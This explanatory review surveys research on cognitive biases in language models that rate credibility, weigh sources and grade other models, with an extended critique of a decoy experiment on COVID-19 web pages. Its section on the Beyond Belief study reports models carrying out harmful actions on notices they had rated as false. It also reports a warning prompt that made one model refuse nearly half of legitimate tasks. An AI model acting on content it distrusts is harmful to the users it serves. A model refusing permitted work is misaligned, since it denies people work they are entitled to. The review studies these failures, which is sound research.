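# Reducing and auditing cognitive bias in language models that judge and summarize information

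## How language models judge information and how their biases are measured

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, using patterns from an enormous body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People first used them mostly to write, but now also use them to decide what to believe. When used this way, the models show cognitive biases, a term psychologists introduced for people. In a model, a cognitive bias is a systematic shift in judgment caused by something that should not affect the answer. The term describes behavior and does not imply that the model has a mind.

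Language models that judge and summarize information commonly do four tasks. The first is credibility judgment, which means assessing how far a source or document deserves belief, as when a parent asks a chatbot how reliable a website about children's fevers is. Credibility is separate from relevance, since a page can be exactly on topic and still be worthless. The second task is deciding between conflicting sources, as when a tenant pastes in two articles that disagree about when a landlord may keep a deposit and asks which is right. The third is information synthesis, which means combining several documents into one text, as when a commuter asks for the morning's news in five sentences. The fourth is grading another model's output, as when a company has one model grade the replies that another drafted for its customers. A model that does this is called a judge model.

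### What counts as a cognitive bias

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described many of these biases in people in the 1970s. One of the best known is anchoring, in which a number that someone has just seen pulls their next estimate toward it, even when the number is arbitrary. In one test from *CogBias* (2026), a collection of tests for models, the model must estimate how common a disease is just after being asked "Is it more or less than 80%?" Its estimate is higher than after a low number. The 80% is the cue, the irrelevant element that triggers the bias.

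Other cues matter more when a model has to weigh information. Authority bias means favoring a claim because it carries signs of expertise, regardless of its evidence. Bandwagon bias means favoring a claim because many people are said to hold it. Position bias means favoring an option because of its place in the list, as when a model's preference between two products flips when their descriptions are swapped. Sycophancy means deferring to the user's stated view. The framing effect occurs when rewording the same facts changes the verdict, and the decoy effect occurs when adding a plainly inferior third option changes the choice between the other two. Anchoring also matters here, since *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that prior scores compromise the independence of a judge model's evaluation.

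Cognitive bias is different from plain error. A model that gives the right answer until someone mentions a misleading number is biased, while one that names Sydney as the capital of Australia regardless of what else is in the prompt is just wrong. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) cites experiments in which models resisted anchors when they were confidently wrong but were swayed by them when they were accurate but unsure. Other kinds of error can also outnumber biased answers. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave twelve classic psychological puzzles to seven models of the GPT-4 generation and found that most wrong answers were simply illogical and did not match the typical human mistake.

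Social prejudice is a bias about groups of people. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes a man when asked to describe a philosopher, because male names and the word "philosopher" appear close together in its training text. The line between social prejudice and cognitive bias is not sharp, and some lists of cognitive biases include stereotyping. Political slant is a tendency for the content of a model's verdicts to favor one side, such as by rating one camp's news outlets above the other's, and it can appear without a cue.

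### The paired test and its score

Researchers measure a cognitive bias in a language model with a paired test. They ask the model the same question with and without a cue that might bias it, and take the difference between the answers as the measure of the bias. They need both answers because a single one doesn't show what the model would have answered without the cue.

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues built 30,000 such pairs. In one pair, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media. It picks a level from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The control version contains only the request to pick a level. In the treatment version, that request follows a question about whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%, a figure supplied by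 a number generator.

Suppose that a model allocates 40% in the control version and 55% in the treatment version. (On a scale of tens, 55% has to be an average over repeated runs, say half at 50% and half at 60%.) The anchor has moved the answer by 15 points. The formula that Malberg and colleagues use for most of their tests divides this difference by the larger of the two answers:

score = k × (control − treatment) / max(control, treatment)

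Here k is either 1 or −1, chosen so that the score is positive when the answer shifts in the same direction as people's answers do. The score can range from −1 to 1. With a high anchor, k is −1, so the score is −1 × (40 − 55) / 55, or 0.27. A score of 0 would mean that the anchor had no effect, and a negative score would mean that the model's answer moved away from the anchor.

Other formulas are also reasonable. The same authors have a general version that measures each answer's distance from a reference point. If the anchor of 87 is that point, the distance shrinks from 47 to 32 and the score is 15/47, or 0.32. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) instead divides the change in the answer by the length of the scale. The answers move from option 5 to halfway between options 6 and 7, which is 1.5 steps out of a possible 10, so the score is 0.15. The choice of formula matters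 most at the bottom of the scale, where a move from 0% to 10% earns the maximum of 1 under the simple ratio and only 0.1 under Kraishan's formula. Because a score of 0.27 in one study and 0.15 in another may describe identical behavior, scores can be safely compared only within a study.

Models may favor an option for its place in the list, so Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests. Models can also give contradictory answers to the same prompt, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi found when they asked each question ten times, so a difference within one pair may be noise. Malberg and colleagues also included a dummy model that answers at random. Its average score is 0.00 because positive and negative scores cancel out. With the signs removed, its average is 0.54, higher than that of any real model they tested. Reporting only the size of the shifts,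 without their direction, therefore counts noise as bias.

This measurement also assumes that the cue is irrelevant, which can be hard to establish. In the budget question, a manager who hears "more than 87%?" might reasonably take the number as a hint. To address this, Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, presents the same number in two ways: as the output of an unrelated random-number generator, where a shift toward it is clearly a bias, and as a figure from a reliable reference source, where a shift may be justified.

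A model's account of what it trusts may not match its choices. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) reports a January 2026 rerun of its experiments on newer models. These models said they trusted algorithms much more than the earlier models had, but their choices showed slightly less trust.

### How common the biases are

Malberg and colleagues wrote 200 decision scenarios around the 30 biases most discussed in the management literature, leaving out a few that they could not test or that duplicated others. They tested 20 models, in versions released between January and September 2024, ranging from GPT-4o down to a Llama model with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each of the 30 biases appeared in at least some of the models. The average score was 0.41 for framing, 0.39 for anchoring and 0.33 for the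 bandwagon effect. A few biases were reversed. For example, people tend to prefer the status quo, but the models on average preferred change, with a score of −0.42.

A model with low average bias can still show a strong bias of one particular kind. Gemini 1.5 Pro had one of the lowest overall levels of bias, and Malberg and colleagues singled it out as the least biased of the highly capable models. But its bandwagon score was 0.71, among the highest of the models tested, while Mistral Small scored 0.01 on the same test. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for choosing a model to weigh public opinion against evidence.

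Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested more models on fewer biases. They worked with psychologists to write 220 scenarios for eight biases, varied the details and the amount of context, and collected about 2.9 million answers from 45 models. They decided in advance which answer to each question would count as biased, then counted how often a model gave it, rather than subtracting one answer from another. The models' average rates of biased answers ranged from 17.8% for OpenAI's o4-mini to 57.3% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters.

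Larger models were less biased, up to a point. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the bias rate fell from 57.3% in the smallest model to 30.6% in the 32-billion-parameter model, but the 72-billion-parameter model did no better. A more detailed prompt cut availability bias (judging how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind) from 27.8% to 12.9%, but it made models more likely to blame people's character for behavior that circumstances might explain. They did this in 33.3% of cases with the least detailed prompt and in up to 47.7% with more detail.

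These percentages are less reliable than they look. A program extracted each answer by matching phrases and the tone of the words around them. An answer that addressed none of the options counted as not biased, so rambling answers could make a model look more resistant to bias than it was.

Both panels are now old, and the newest models that Knipper and colleagues tested date from the spring of 2025. Evidence on later models is thinner and more mixed. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) included classic psychological puzzles in its experiments, and the latest commercial models no longer made the errors that earlier studies had reported. Jhang cites a comparison in which GPT-5 broke rules of probability in 18.8% of its judgments, compared with 58.5% for people. Famous puzzles are a weak test, though, because their solutions are common in the text that models learn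 from.

Kraishan reran 30 of the Malberg items on seven models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, with ten runs for each version of a question. Every model showed anchoring, with an average of 0.16. Framing now shifted the models' answers in the opposite direction from humans', at −0.34. The reasoning version was no less biased than the plain version in any of the four model families, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce bias. The results for individual biases are fragile because each was tested with only five items, but the anchoring and framing effects were both statistically significant.

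Jhang's experiments, from November 2026, cover the newest models on record. Jhang set high and low anchors around the true value and measured how far the estimates followed, on an index where 1 means that they moved as far as the anchors did. The small Qwen3-8B scored about 0.95. A random number had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5. This need not contradict Kraishan, because Jhang asked factual questions and a marketing budget has no correct value. GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer so many of the factual questions correctly that Jhang dropped its anchoring results from the formal tests. Rating a source or weighing two conflicting articles is often more like setting a budget than answering a factual question, so the good results on factual questions offer little reassurance about those tasks.

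### Whether a less biased model decides better

Dentella and colleagues question the goal of removing cognitive biases from language models. They write that almost everyone agrees social prejudice should be removed, but that the case for removing cognitive biases rests on two rarely defended assumptions.

Dentella and colleagues dispute the first claim, that these biases do thinking no good. They argue that mental shortcuts let people reach satisfactory solutions in many situations, and that a bias can be an adaptation to a context as well as an error. For example, most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are identical. This preference is a logical mistake, but a physician who has considered the available alternatives may choose the survival wording to give the patient hope.

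The second assumption is that a model without biases is neutral, but someone has to decide what the corrected answer should be. Dentella and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it swerves and hits one. A bias toward inaction would keep the car going straight, and removing that bias would make it swerve, but neither course is neutral. Even someone who favors debiasing must choose which biases to remove, and a bias's usefulness varies with the situation and the people involved. Users, who already trust automated tools too much, may also take "bias-free" to mean impartial.

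A model can have a low average bias score without judging well. In the Malberg tests, the smallest Llama had the average score closest to zero, at 0.03, but it failed to choose any option in 33% of cases. The dummy model that answered at random had no bias on average.

A paired test demands less than the car example suggests. It requires only that the answer stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes, so nobody has to specify the right answer. Requiring that a verdict on two articles not depend on which one comes first imposes no worldview, unless the list is a ranking and the order carries information. Shortcuts may help people who are short of time and memory, but they do not necessarily help a model. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that models reproduce human biases even when the text labels them as biases, and even when copying them lowers the model's own expected payoff.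 That looks like imitation rather than a sensible way to save effort.

The objection does apply to cues that are sometimes worth following. Experts are right more often than laypeople, and wide agreement is often evidence. In one of Jhang's experiments, models had to judge which of two options was better for somebody, and advice from an independent adviser who had studied the person's circumstances influenced them strongly, as it should have. If debiasing made a model ignore such advice, the model would be overcorrecting, which means rejecting sound information because it resembles a known cue. Some tests also use a debatable standard. Knipper and colleagues count it as bias to take a sure 100 coins over a gamble worth 150 on average, though a cautious person with little money might well prefer the sure 100. A lower score for position bias is therefore an improvement almost by definition,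 but a lower score for authority or bandwagon bias means little until someone has also checked how the model treats real experts and well-founded consensus.

### Debiasing and auditing

Dentella and colleagues write that describing a model's biases is uncontroversial, but that intervening on them needs a defense. The same distinction separates auditing from debiasing. Auditing measures a system's biases without changing the system. Debiasing is any change to data, prompt, model or procedure that aims to reduce a cognitive bias. An external audit is a test of a deployed system by people who did not build it.

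Reducing bias through further training requires control over the model, and reducing it by changing the prompt requires control over the product. An auditor only needs to send questions and record the answers, which is cheap. Malberg and colleagues spent a total of $793.55 running their models. Some projects both measure and reduce bias. In *Cognitive Bias in Decision-Making with LLMs*, Echterhoff, Liu and colleagues use one framework to uncover, evaluate and reduce biases in high-stakes decisions.

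The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) warns that biases which developers have reduced in one context often return in another, so even after a model passes a test in the laboratory, auditors have to repeat it on the product that people use. Kraishan adds that auditors should test each bias separately and in both directions. An auditor who checked only whether framing affects a model the way it affects people would have passed all seven of Kraishan's models, even though the wording still changed their answers.

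## The decoy experiment on COVID-19 treatment pages and the four remedies it proposed

In the decoy effect, a shopper torn between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one becomes more likely to choose the better one if the shop adds a third camera that costs just as much but takes worse pictures. Hardly anyone buys the third camera, but it makes the better one look like good value. In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) tested whether an obviously false medical web page similarly makes a subtler false page next to it seem more believable to people and language models. Based on the results, they argued for four ways to reduce and audit such biases.

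### The pages, the people and the models

Liu and He chose three questions about COVID-19 treatments: whether monoclonal antibodies (laboratory-made proteins that attack the virus) cure the disease, whether ACE inhibitors and ARBs (two kinds of blood pressure drug) make it worse, and whether hydroxychloroquine (an antimalarial drug) treats it. The questions came from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests for search technology, and outside experts had already answered each one yes or no. Few people without medical training know much about these drugs, so the participants had to rely largely on what they read.

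Each question had four searches with ten results each. The results that mattered were at the top: a page with correct information, a misleading but plausible page (the target), and a plainly false page on the same narrow subject as the target (the decoy). On hydroxychloroquine, for example, the target and the decoy both dealt with the drug's effect on symptoms, while the correct page dealt with hospitalized patients. It was therefore natural to compare the decoy with the target rather than with the correct page. To sharpen the contrast, Liu and He filled the target's summary with details such as medical centers, numbers of participants and success rates.

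The human part of the study had 617 participants, all native English speakers with no medical education. Liu and He dropped those who rushed or gave every page the same rating, which left 540 people, 45 for each combination of question and test group. Each person worked through the four searches on one question, opened at least three results per search and rated the credibility of each page on a five-point scale. Half of the groups had decoys in their results.

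Liu and He then gave the same task to nine models from the first seven months of 2024, three each from the GPT, Claude and Llama families. In the prompt, they told the model to act as a searcher without medical expertise, gave it the titles and full texts of three pages, and asked it to rate each page's credibility from 1 to 5. They also warned it not to confuse credibility with relevance. They ran each prompt 45 times on each model, to match the 45 people. In the main version, the model went through all four searches in order, with its earlier queries and ratings still in the prompt, much as a person would remember them. The design is a paired test, except that a random page replaced the decoy in the control version.

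### How far the ratings moved

GPT-4o showed the effect most clearly. When the target page appeared with the decoy instead of a random page, its average rating rose from 3.02 to 3.51 on one question, from 2.88 to 3.27 on another, and from 3.29 to 3.62 on the third. The largest rise, 0.49, is about the same as half of the ratings going up by one point. On the second question, a search tool that discarded pages rated below 3 would have rejected the misleading page when it appeared with a random page but kept it when it appeared with the decoy.

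With decoys present, every model still gave the correct pages the highest average rating. For monoclonal antibodies, however, some models distinguished the correct page from the target less clearly.

Across the 27 comparisons (nine models on three questions), the target's rating rose by a statistically significant amount in 15 and fell significantly in five. Liu and He conclude that the decoy effect is more widespread in models than in people. But a shift of the same size is harder to detect in people, because their ratings varied much more than the models' did. People also chose which results to open, so some may never have read the decoy, while the models received all three pages every time.

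The cause of the rating changes is also somewhat uncertain. For comparison, Liu and He replaced the decoy with a random page, which was often credible but had little relevance to the question. If the target scores higher beside the decoy, the decoy may have raised its score, or the credible page may have lowered it. The neighboring page affected the rating in either case, but only the first is a decoy effect in the usual sense. The prompt also doesn't define what a 3 means, so a model might reasonably use the scale to compare the three pages with one another. That is still a problem for someone who sees only the final score and doesn't know which other pages were shown with it.

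### Are larger and newer models more vulnerable?

According to Liu and He, larger and more recent models were better at telling credible pages from misinformation but also more likely to raise the target's rating when a decoy was present. The second claim seems inconsistent with their own data.

GPT-4o fits it. But Llama-3-8B showed the effect on two questions, while Llama-3-70B, from the same series and with almost nine times as many parameters, showed it on only one. GPT-4o-mini was released slightly later than the version of GPT-4o in the experiment, and on one question the decoy had a strong opposite effect on its ratings, making the misleading page look worse. Nine models that differ in maker, size, age and training are too few to show which of these differences matters.

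The random page may also have made better judges look more vulnerable. The Llama models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini gave the random pages low credibility ratings, probably because they treated irrelevance as unreliability despite the warning in the prompt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly rated those pages as credible. When the decoy replaced the random page, GPT-4o therefore got a page it rated badly in place of one it rated well. GPT-3.5 rated both pages badly, which left much less contrast to produce an effect.

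The effect of model size also varies in work on other tasks. A January 2026 working paper, *Behavioral Economics of AI*, compares model versions and sizes using experiments that economists and psychologists designed for people. Larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers on tasks about preferences but often gave rational answers on tasks about beliefs. Judging whether to believe a medical page is more like the belief tasks. Knipper and colleagues likewise found less bias in larger Qwen models, up to a point.

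### Repeated numbers and repeated runs

Some figures in the preprint cannot be right. In the results for whole sessions, the average ratings for Claude 3 Haiku match averages for Llama-3-70B, but the t values differ. (A t value expresses the difference between two averages relative to the variation in the ratings.) Averages for Claude 3 Sonnet in the session results also appear under Llama-3-70B in another table. Two models from different companies are unlikely to agree repeatedly to the second decimal place, so someone probably copied rows by mistake. The tables don't show which model the numbers belong to. The three models account for nine of the 27 comparisons, so the count of 15 rises is also uncertain.

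No correction seems to have appeared. As of January 2026, Liu and He had posted only the original version of the paper, dated November 23, 2024. Liu's 2025 curriculum vitae still listed it among manuscripts under review or available only as preprints. Liu and He's separate study of decoys and human searchers appeared at a conference that year.

Another weakness of the significance tests is that they treat repeated runs of the same prompt as independent. The t values for the GPT and Llama models imply 180 ratings in each condition, from 45 runs of each of four searches. Repeated runs measure how much one model's answer varies on one set of pages, but not whether the effect would carry over to other pages, and there were only four sets of pages per question. Since t grows with the square root of the number of ratings, counting 180 instead of four makes it 6.7 times as large for the same difference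 and spread. The t values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply only about 60 ratings, which would mean 15 runs of each prompt, and the reported design doesn't explain why.

The GPT-4o result is the most reliable, because its rows are not among the repeated ones described above and its ratings moved in the same direction on all three questions. The experiment covers only three questions on one disease. It is still good evidence that a neighboring page can shift a model's credibility judgment by a third to half a point, but it doesn't reliably show which models are most at risk.

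### Judging each search without memory of the last

The experiment does provide evidence about one remedy outside the four that Liu and He propose. They ran every model a second time with only the current search in the prompt, leaving out earlier queries and ratings. GPT-4o's rises shrank from 0.49, 0.39 and 0.33 to 0.08, 0.15 and 0.28, or from 0.40 to 0.17 on average. Across all the models, the number of significant rises fell from 15 to six.

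Significant falls, however, increased from five to eight, and these are also a form of bias. Removing the memory reduced the number of comparisons with a significant shift in either direction from 20 to 14, a smaller improvement than the drop in rises alone. Both totals are approximate because of the repeated rows.

The remedy takes almost no effort, since it only requires starting a fresh conversation for each search. But it discards information that may be useful. A reader who has just learned from one page that a large trial of a drug failed is right to be more skeptical of the next page that praises the drug. The remedy is also of limited use in information synthesis, which requires considering the documents together. Even in this experiment, the model without memory saw three pages side by side. Showing it one page at a time would have removed the decoy altogether, but Liu and He did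 not try that.

### Threshold priming

A related experiment suggests why memory might strengthen the effect. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied threshold priming, in which the quality of earlier documents sets a standard for later ones. It measured relevance, not credibility, on a scale from 0 to 3. For a query such as "how long is life cycle of flea", the researchers took several passages that human assessors had rated 2 and placed them after useless passages in one batch and after excellent passages in another. They then compared the model's scores for the identical passages.

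In batches of four earlier and four later passages, most models scored the later passages higher when the earlier ones were useless. GPT-4 did this on nine of the ten topics, and GPT-3.5 and the two Llama 2 models did it on eight each. Llama-2-70B did not show this pattern in longer batches. With four earlier and eight later passages, it showed no overall difference, and with eight of each, it scored the later passages slightly lower when the earlier ones were useless. One topic, a query about Medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation, did not produce the effect in any of the four models.

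By the third or fourth search in the decoy experiment, a model's record contained several decoys it had rated poorly. Those low ratings may have pushed up later ones, including the target's. Liu and He did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the effect being weaker without memory.

Chen, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce threshold priming by assigning the model a personality. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Some studies of people have linked traits such as openness to weaker cognitive biases. The team had a model write instructions for imitating ten personalities, each high or low on one trait. They put these instructions in the prompts of GPT-3.5, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They then compared the size of the priming effect with and without each personality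 on 49 topics, in eight setups that varied the length of the batches and the relevance of the shared passages.

The results look more like noise than a psychological effect. High agreeableness reduced priming in all eight setups on both Llama models and in none on GPT-3.5. High conscientiousness helped GPT-3.5 in five setups and Llama-3-70B in none. Low conscientiousness and low neuroticism did best overall, each with 18 improvements out of 24, but no personality was best for every model.

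It is not clear that personality had much to do with the reduction in priming. On Llama-3-8B, the ten personalities together reduced priming more than the empty prompt in 60 of 80 comparisons, including for exact opposites such as high and low openness. On GPT-3.5 they did so in only 27 of 80, so a typical personality made priming worse. Perhaps any added paragraph would have had the same effect. A control with irrelevant text of the same length could have settled this, but the only baseline was no added text. The counts also don't show how large the improvements were. The team did not check whether the scores became more accurate, which is a serious gap because a model that gave every passage a 2 would show no priming.

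### The four proposals

Liu and He propose that developers train models on data that represents more perspectives and build algorithms that detect and correct cognitive bias while a model is making its judgment. They also propose giving readers tools that flag suspect outputs in real time and having outsiders regularly audit the models. The experiment tested none of these four remedies, but its results give some idea of what each would have to achieve.

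More varied training data is the remedy hardest to connect to the decoy effect. A missing point of view does not explain why GPT-4o rated a page higher after the neighboring page changed. Better data might help more with a different failure in the same experiment. In the control version, some of the older models rated the correct page on monoclonal antibodies below the misleading one, possibly because their training data ended too early, which would be a gap in knowledge rather than a cognitive bias.

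An algorithm that corrects a rating has to estimate what the rating would have been without the decoy. It can't subtract a fixed amount, because GPT-4o's shift ranged from 0.33 to 0.49 depending on the question. On one question GPT-4o-mini's rating shifted the other way, so subtracting would have made it worse. One alternative is to run the judgment again with a different neighboring page and compare the two ratings, which at least doubles the computation.

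A flag leaves the verdict unchanged and relies on the reader to adjust for the bias. A reader looking at GPT-4o's rating of 3.51 would need to know that the same page had scored 3.02 in a different set of pages. A bare warning about possible bias doesn't give the size or direction of the error, and readers would learn to ignore flags if they also appeared on sound verdicts.

An audit can show a developer or buyer where a model is biased, provided the test resembles real use. Testing without memory can understate the bias. An auditor who asked GPT-4o about each search in a fresh conversation would have found a rise of only 0.08, while someone working through a whole session would have seen a rise of 0.49 on the same question.

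### When a model acts on what it distrusts

These proposals all aim at better judgments, but models increasingly also send messages, make payments and change calendars, and a sound judgment helps in those tasks only if the model acts on it. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do. They wrote 196 false notices, such as a fraudulent request for payment or a false announcement of a new location, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organization. Five models first rated a notice's credibility on a seven-point scale. They then received a user's request to act on the notice and simulated tools for doing so.

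The models often acted on false notices even after giving them low credibility ratings. When they had rated a false notice 3 or lower, Gemini-3.6-Flash, the most cautious of the five, still carried out the harmful action in 27% of cases, and Qwen3-14B did so in 99%. Gemini refused every request for credentials or payment but followed 48% of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, to which it had given an average credibility rating of only 1.70.

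Some of this is obedience to the user rather than gullibility. When the user only forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions on distrusted notices fell from 67% to 27%. A person whose boss tells them to move a meeting may well do it despite doubting the email that prompted the change, and the models could not check the false details. Still, an evaluation based only on credibility ratings would have missed most of the harm.

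The trust rating also changed the behavior it was supposed to predict. Without the rating step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. Asking a model how much it trusts something before it acts is therefore a mild remedy, and a test that always asks will make a model look safer than it is in ordinary use.

Kanaan and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm with a short warning about misinformation. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model carried out, with the credibility rating always first.

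| Model | False notices, no warning | False notices, with warning | Legitimate notices, no warning | Legitimate notices, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |

Gemma-2-27B had the best balance, with harmful actions falling by 20 points and legitimate work by only seven. Gemini became the safest model, but it also stopped doing almost half of the legitimate tasks it had done before, an overcorrection few users would tolerate. The warning's content mattered, because unrelated text of the same length barely changed the rate of harmful actions. Longer messages that added examples of misinformation and refuted them did no better than the plain warning on any model.

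Further training had a larger effect. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the correct action. They then tested the models on 204 attacks based on real scam texts and false claims from fact-checking archives. Harmful actions fell from 78% to 27% on Llama and from 87% to 16% on Gemma, again with the rating first. After training, Llama carried out 97% of legitimate requests, but Gemma's rate fell from 98% to 84%. The reduction in harmful actions depended on including false notices in the training. Models given the same amount of training on genuine notices alone became more compliant and carried out 97% to 99% of the attacks.

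Much of the protection depended on the rating question. When Kanaan and colleagues left it out, the trained Gemma carried out 44% of the attacks and the trained Llama 71%. Llama's results varied so much across three training runs that its improvement over the models trained on genuine notices alone might be due to chance.

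## Swapping training data between models to find where biases come from

The first remedy Liu and He propose is training data that represents more perspectives. Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Then, in instruction finetuning, it learns to behave like an assistant from a much smaller set of example requests and answers.

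Developers could add more varied data during pretraining or finetuning, but finetuning costs much less. A university group can finetune a medium-sized model in about a week on four graphics processors, while few organizations can afford to pretrain a large model even once. If biases come from the finetuning examples, better examples might remove them cheaply, but if they come from pretraining, a developer might have to pretrain the model again.

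### Whether finetuning creates the biases

Early evidence pointed to finetuning as a source of bias. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families for the decoy effect, the certainty effect (preferring a sure gain to a gamble worth more on average) and belief bias (judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is rather than by whether it follows). The biases were stronger in instruction-finetuned models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is plausible because people write many of the example answers used in finetuning and may pass on their own habits of judgment.

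Finetuning doesn't always have this effect. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) reports that every version in a family of open multilingual models favored the first answer in a list, but the finetuned versions did so less. Kraishan cites an earlier study in which typical intuitive errors seen in older GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

Comparing a model before and after finetuning can't establish where a bias comes from, because finetuning might teach the bias or bring out a tendency the model already had.

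### The cross-tuning experiment

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) separated these possibilities by swapping the finetuning data of two models, a method called cross-tuning. The study used OLMo-7B and T5-11B because their training data is public and finetuning had pushed some of their biases in opposite directions. For example, both models scored close to zero for belief bias on logically valid arguments before finetuning, but afterwards OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50.

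OLMo's finetuning data, Tulu-2, consists of conversations between users and assistants. T5's data, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. Itzhak and colleagues finetuned each model on its own data and on the other's. They ran each of the four combinations with three random seeds, producing 12 finetuned models. A seed is a number that sets the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples, so differences between seeds show how much bias scores vary by chance.

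They then tested the models for 32 biases, 30 of them from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, and recorded each model's results as a vector, or list, of 32 scores. These scores work like coordinates, so the distance between two models can be calculated. If biases come from the finetuning data, two models finetuned on Tulu-2 should be close together even if one is an OLMo and the other a T5. If biases come from pretraining, the OLMo models should be close to one another whatever their finetuning data.

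One measure of how well a grouping fits is the silhouette score. For each model, take the average distance *a* to the others in its group and the average distance *b* to the models in the other group:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The score for the whole grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means the grouping explains nothing. Itzhak and colleagues calculated this grouping score from the 32 overall scores and again from 6,000 scores, one for each scenario and bias in the Malberg benchmark. The distances in the table are for the 32 overall scores.

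| Models grouped by | Silhouette, 32 scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scores | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| Finetuning data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping by pretrained model fits better than grouping by finetuning data on every measure. A clustering algorithm given no information about how the models had been trained did about as well when it sorted them into two groups, with silhouette scores of 0.104 and 0.052. On the longer vectors, its groups matched the pretrained models with two exceptions. Grouping by finetuning data was significantly better than chance only on the longer vectors.

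The pattern is clearest for belief bias on valid arguments, where all six OLMo models scored negative and all six T5 models scored positive, regardless of which data they were trained on.

As a check, Itzhak and colleagues ran the same analysis on six models that other groups had finetuned from Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B, using either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The models again grouped better by pretraining than by finetuning data.

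### How much pretraining explains

Itzhak and colleagues found that models with the same pretraining were 11% closer together in their biases than models with different pretraining, and models with the same finetuning data were 4% closer. They conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases. Their data supports the weaker claim that pretraining matters more than finetuning data, since models with the same pretraining still differed a great deal.

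Some of the remaining difference comes from the random seed. Three OLMo models that had the same finetuning data and differed only in their seed scored 0.02, 0.27 and −0.02 for bandwagon bias. For negativity bias, which means giving bad news too much weight, they scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10. A developer who changed the data, retrained once and saw the bandwagon score fall by 0.2 would have little evidence that the new data caused the drop, because changing the seed alone can shift the score by that much.

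The finetuning was also an approximation. To save money, Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their versions recovered at least 85% of the original improvement on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but reproduced the biases less closely. Averaged over seeds, their bias scores correlated at only 0.49 (OLMo) and 0.59 (T5) with those of the original finetuned models. For framing, the original T5 model scored 0.44, while the three approximate versions averaged 0.11. LoRA may also make pretraining look more important than it is, because it changes the model less than full finetuning does. The Llama2 and Mistral models were fully finetuned, so the main result probably doesn't depend on LoRA.

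In this experiment, "pretraining" also includes model size and internal design, because OLMo and T5 differ in both as well as in the text they learned from. Nobody varied the text alone, so the experiment gives no direct evidence that a more diverse pretraining corpus would reduce bias. It does suggest that adding variety during finetuning would adjust biases more than remove them, at least in models of this size and age. Replacing OLMo's entire finetuning set with a very different one moved its average framing score only from 0.52 to 0.47.

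### Later training and the strength of cues

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about where the tendency to follow cues comes from. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) counted how often a cue, such as a user's guess, made a model abandon a correct answer. Llama-3.1-8B did this 11 times before finetuning and about 5,950 times after. In three other model families, the pretrained model also changed far fewer answers than the finetuned one, but in Qwen-2.5 it changed more. They attributed the tendency largely to the training that turns a model into an assistant.

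Three of the same researchers later found a problem with this kind of comparison. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) showed that most pretrained models rarely answer correctly when questions are in chat format, so they have few correct answers to abandon in response to a cue. When the questions were in plain text, pretrained models often followed the cues. On questions that both the pretrained and finetuned versions of a model could answer, finetuning reduced cue-following in four of six models and increased it in one.

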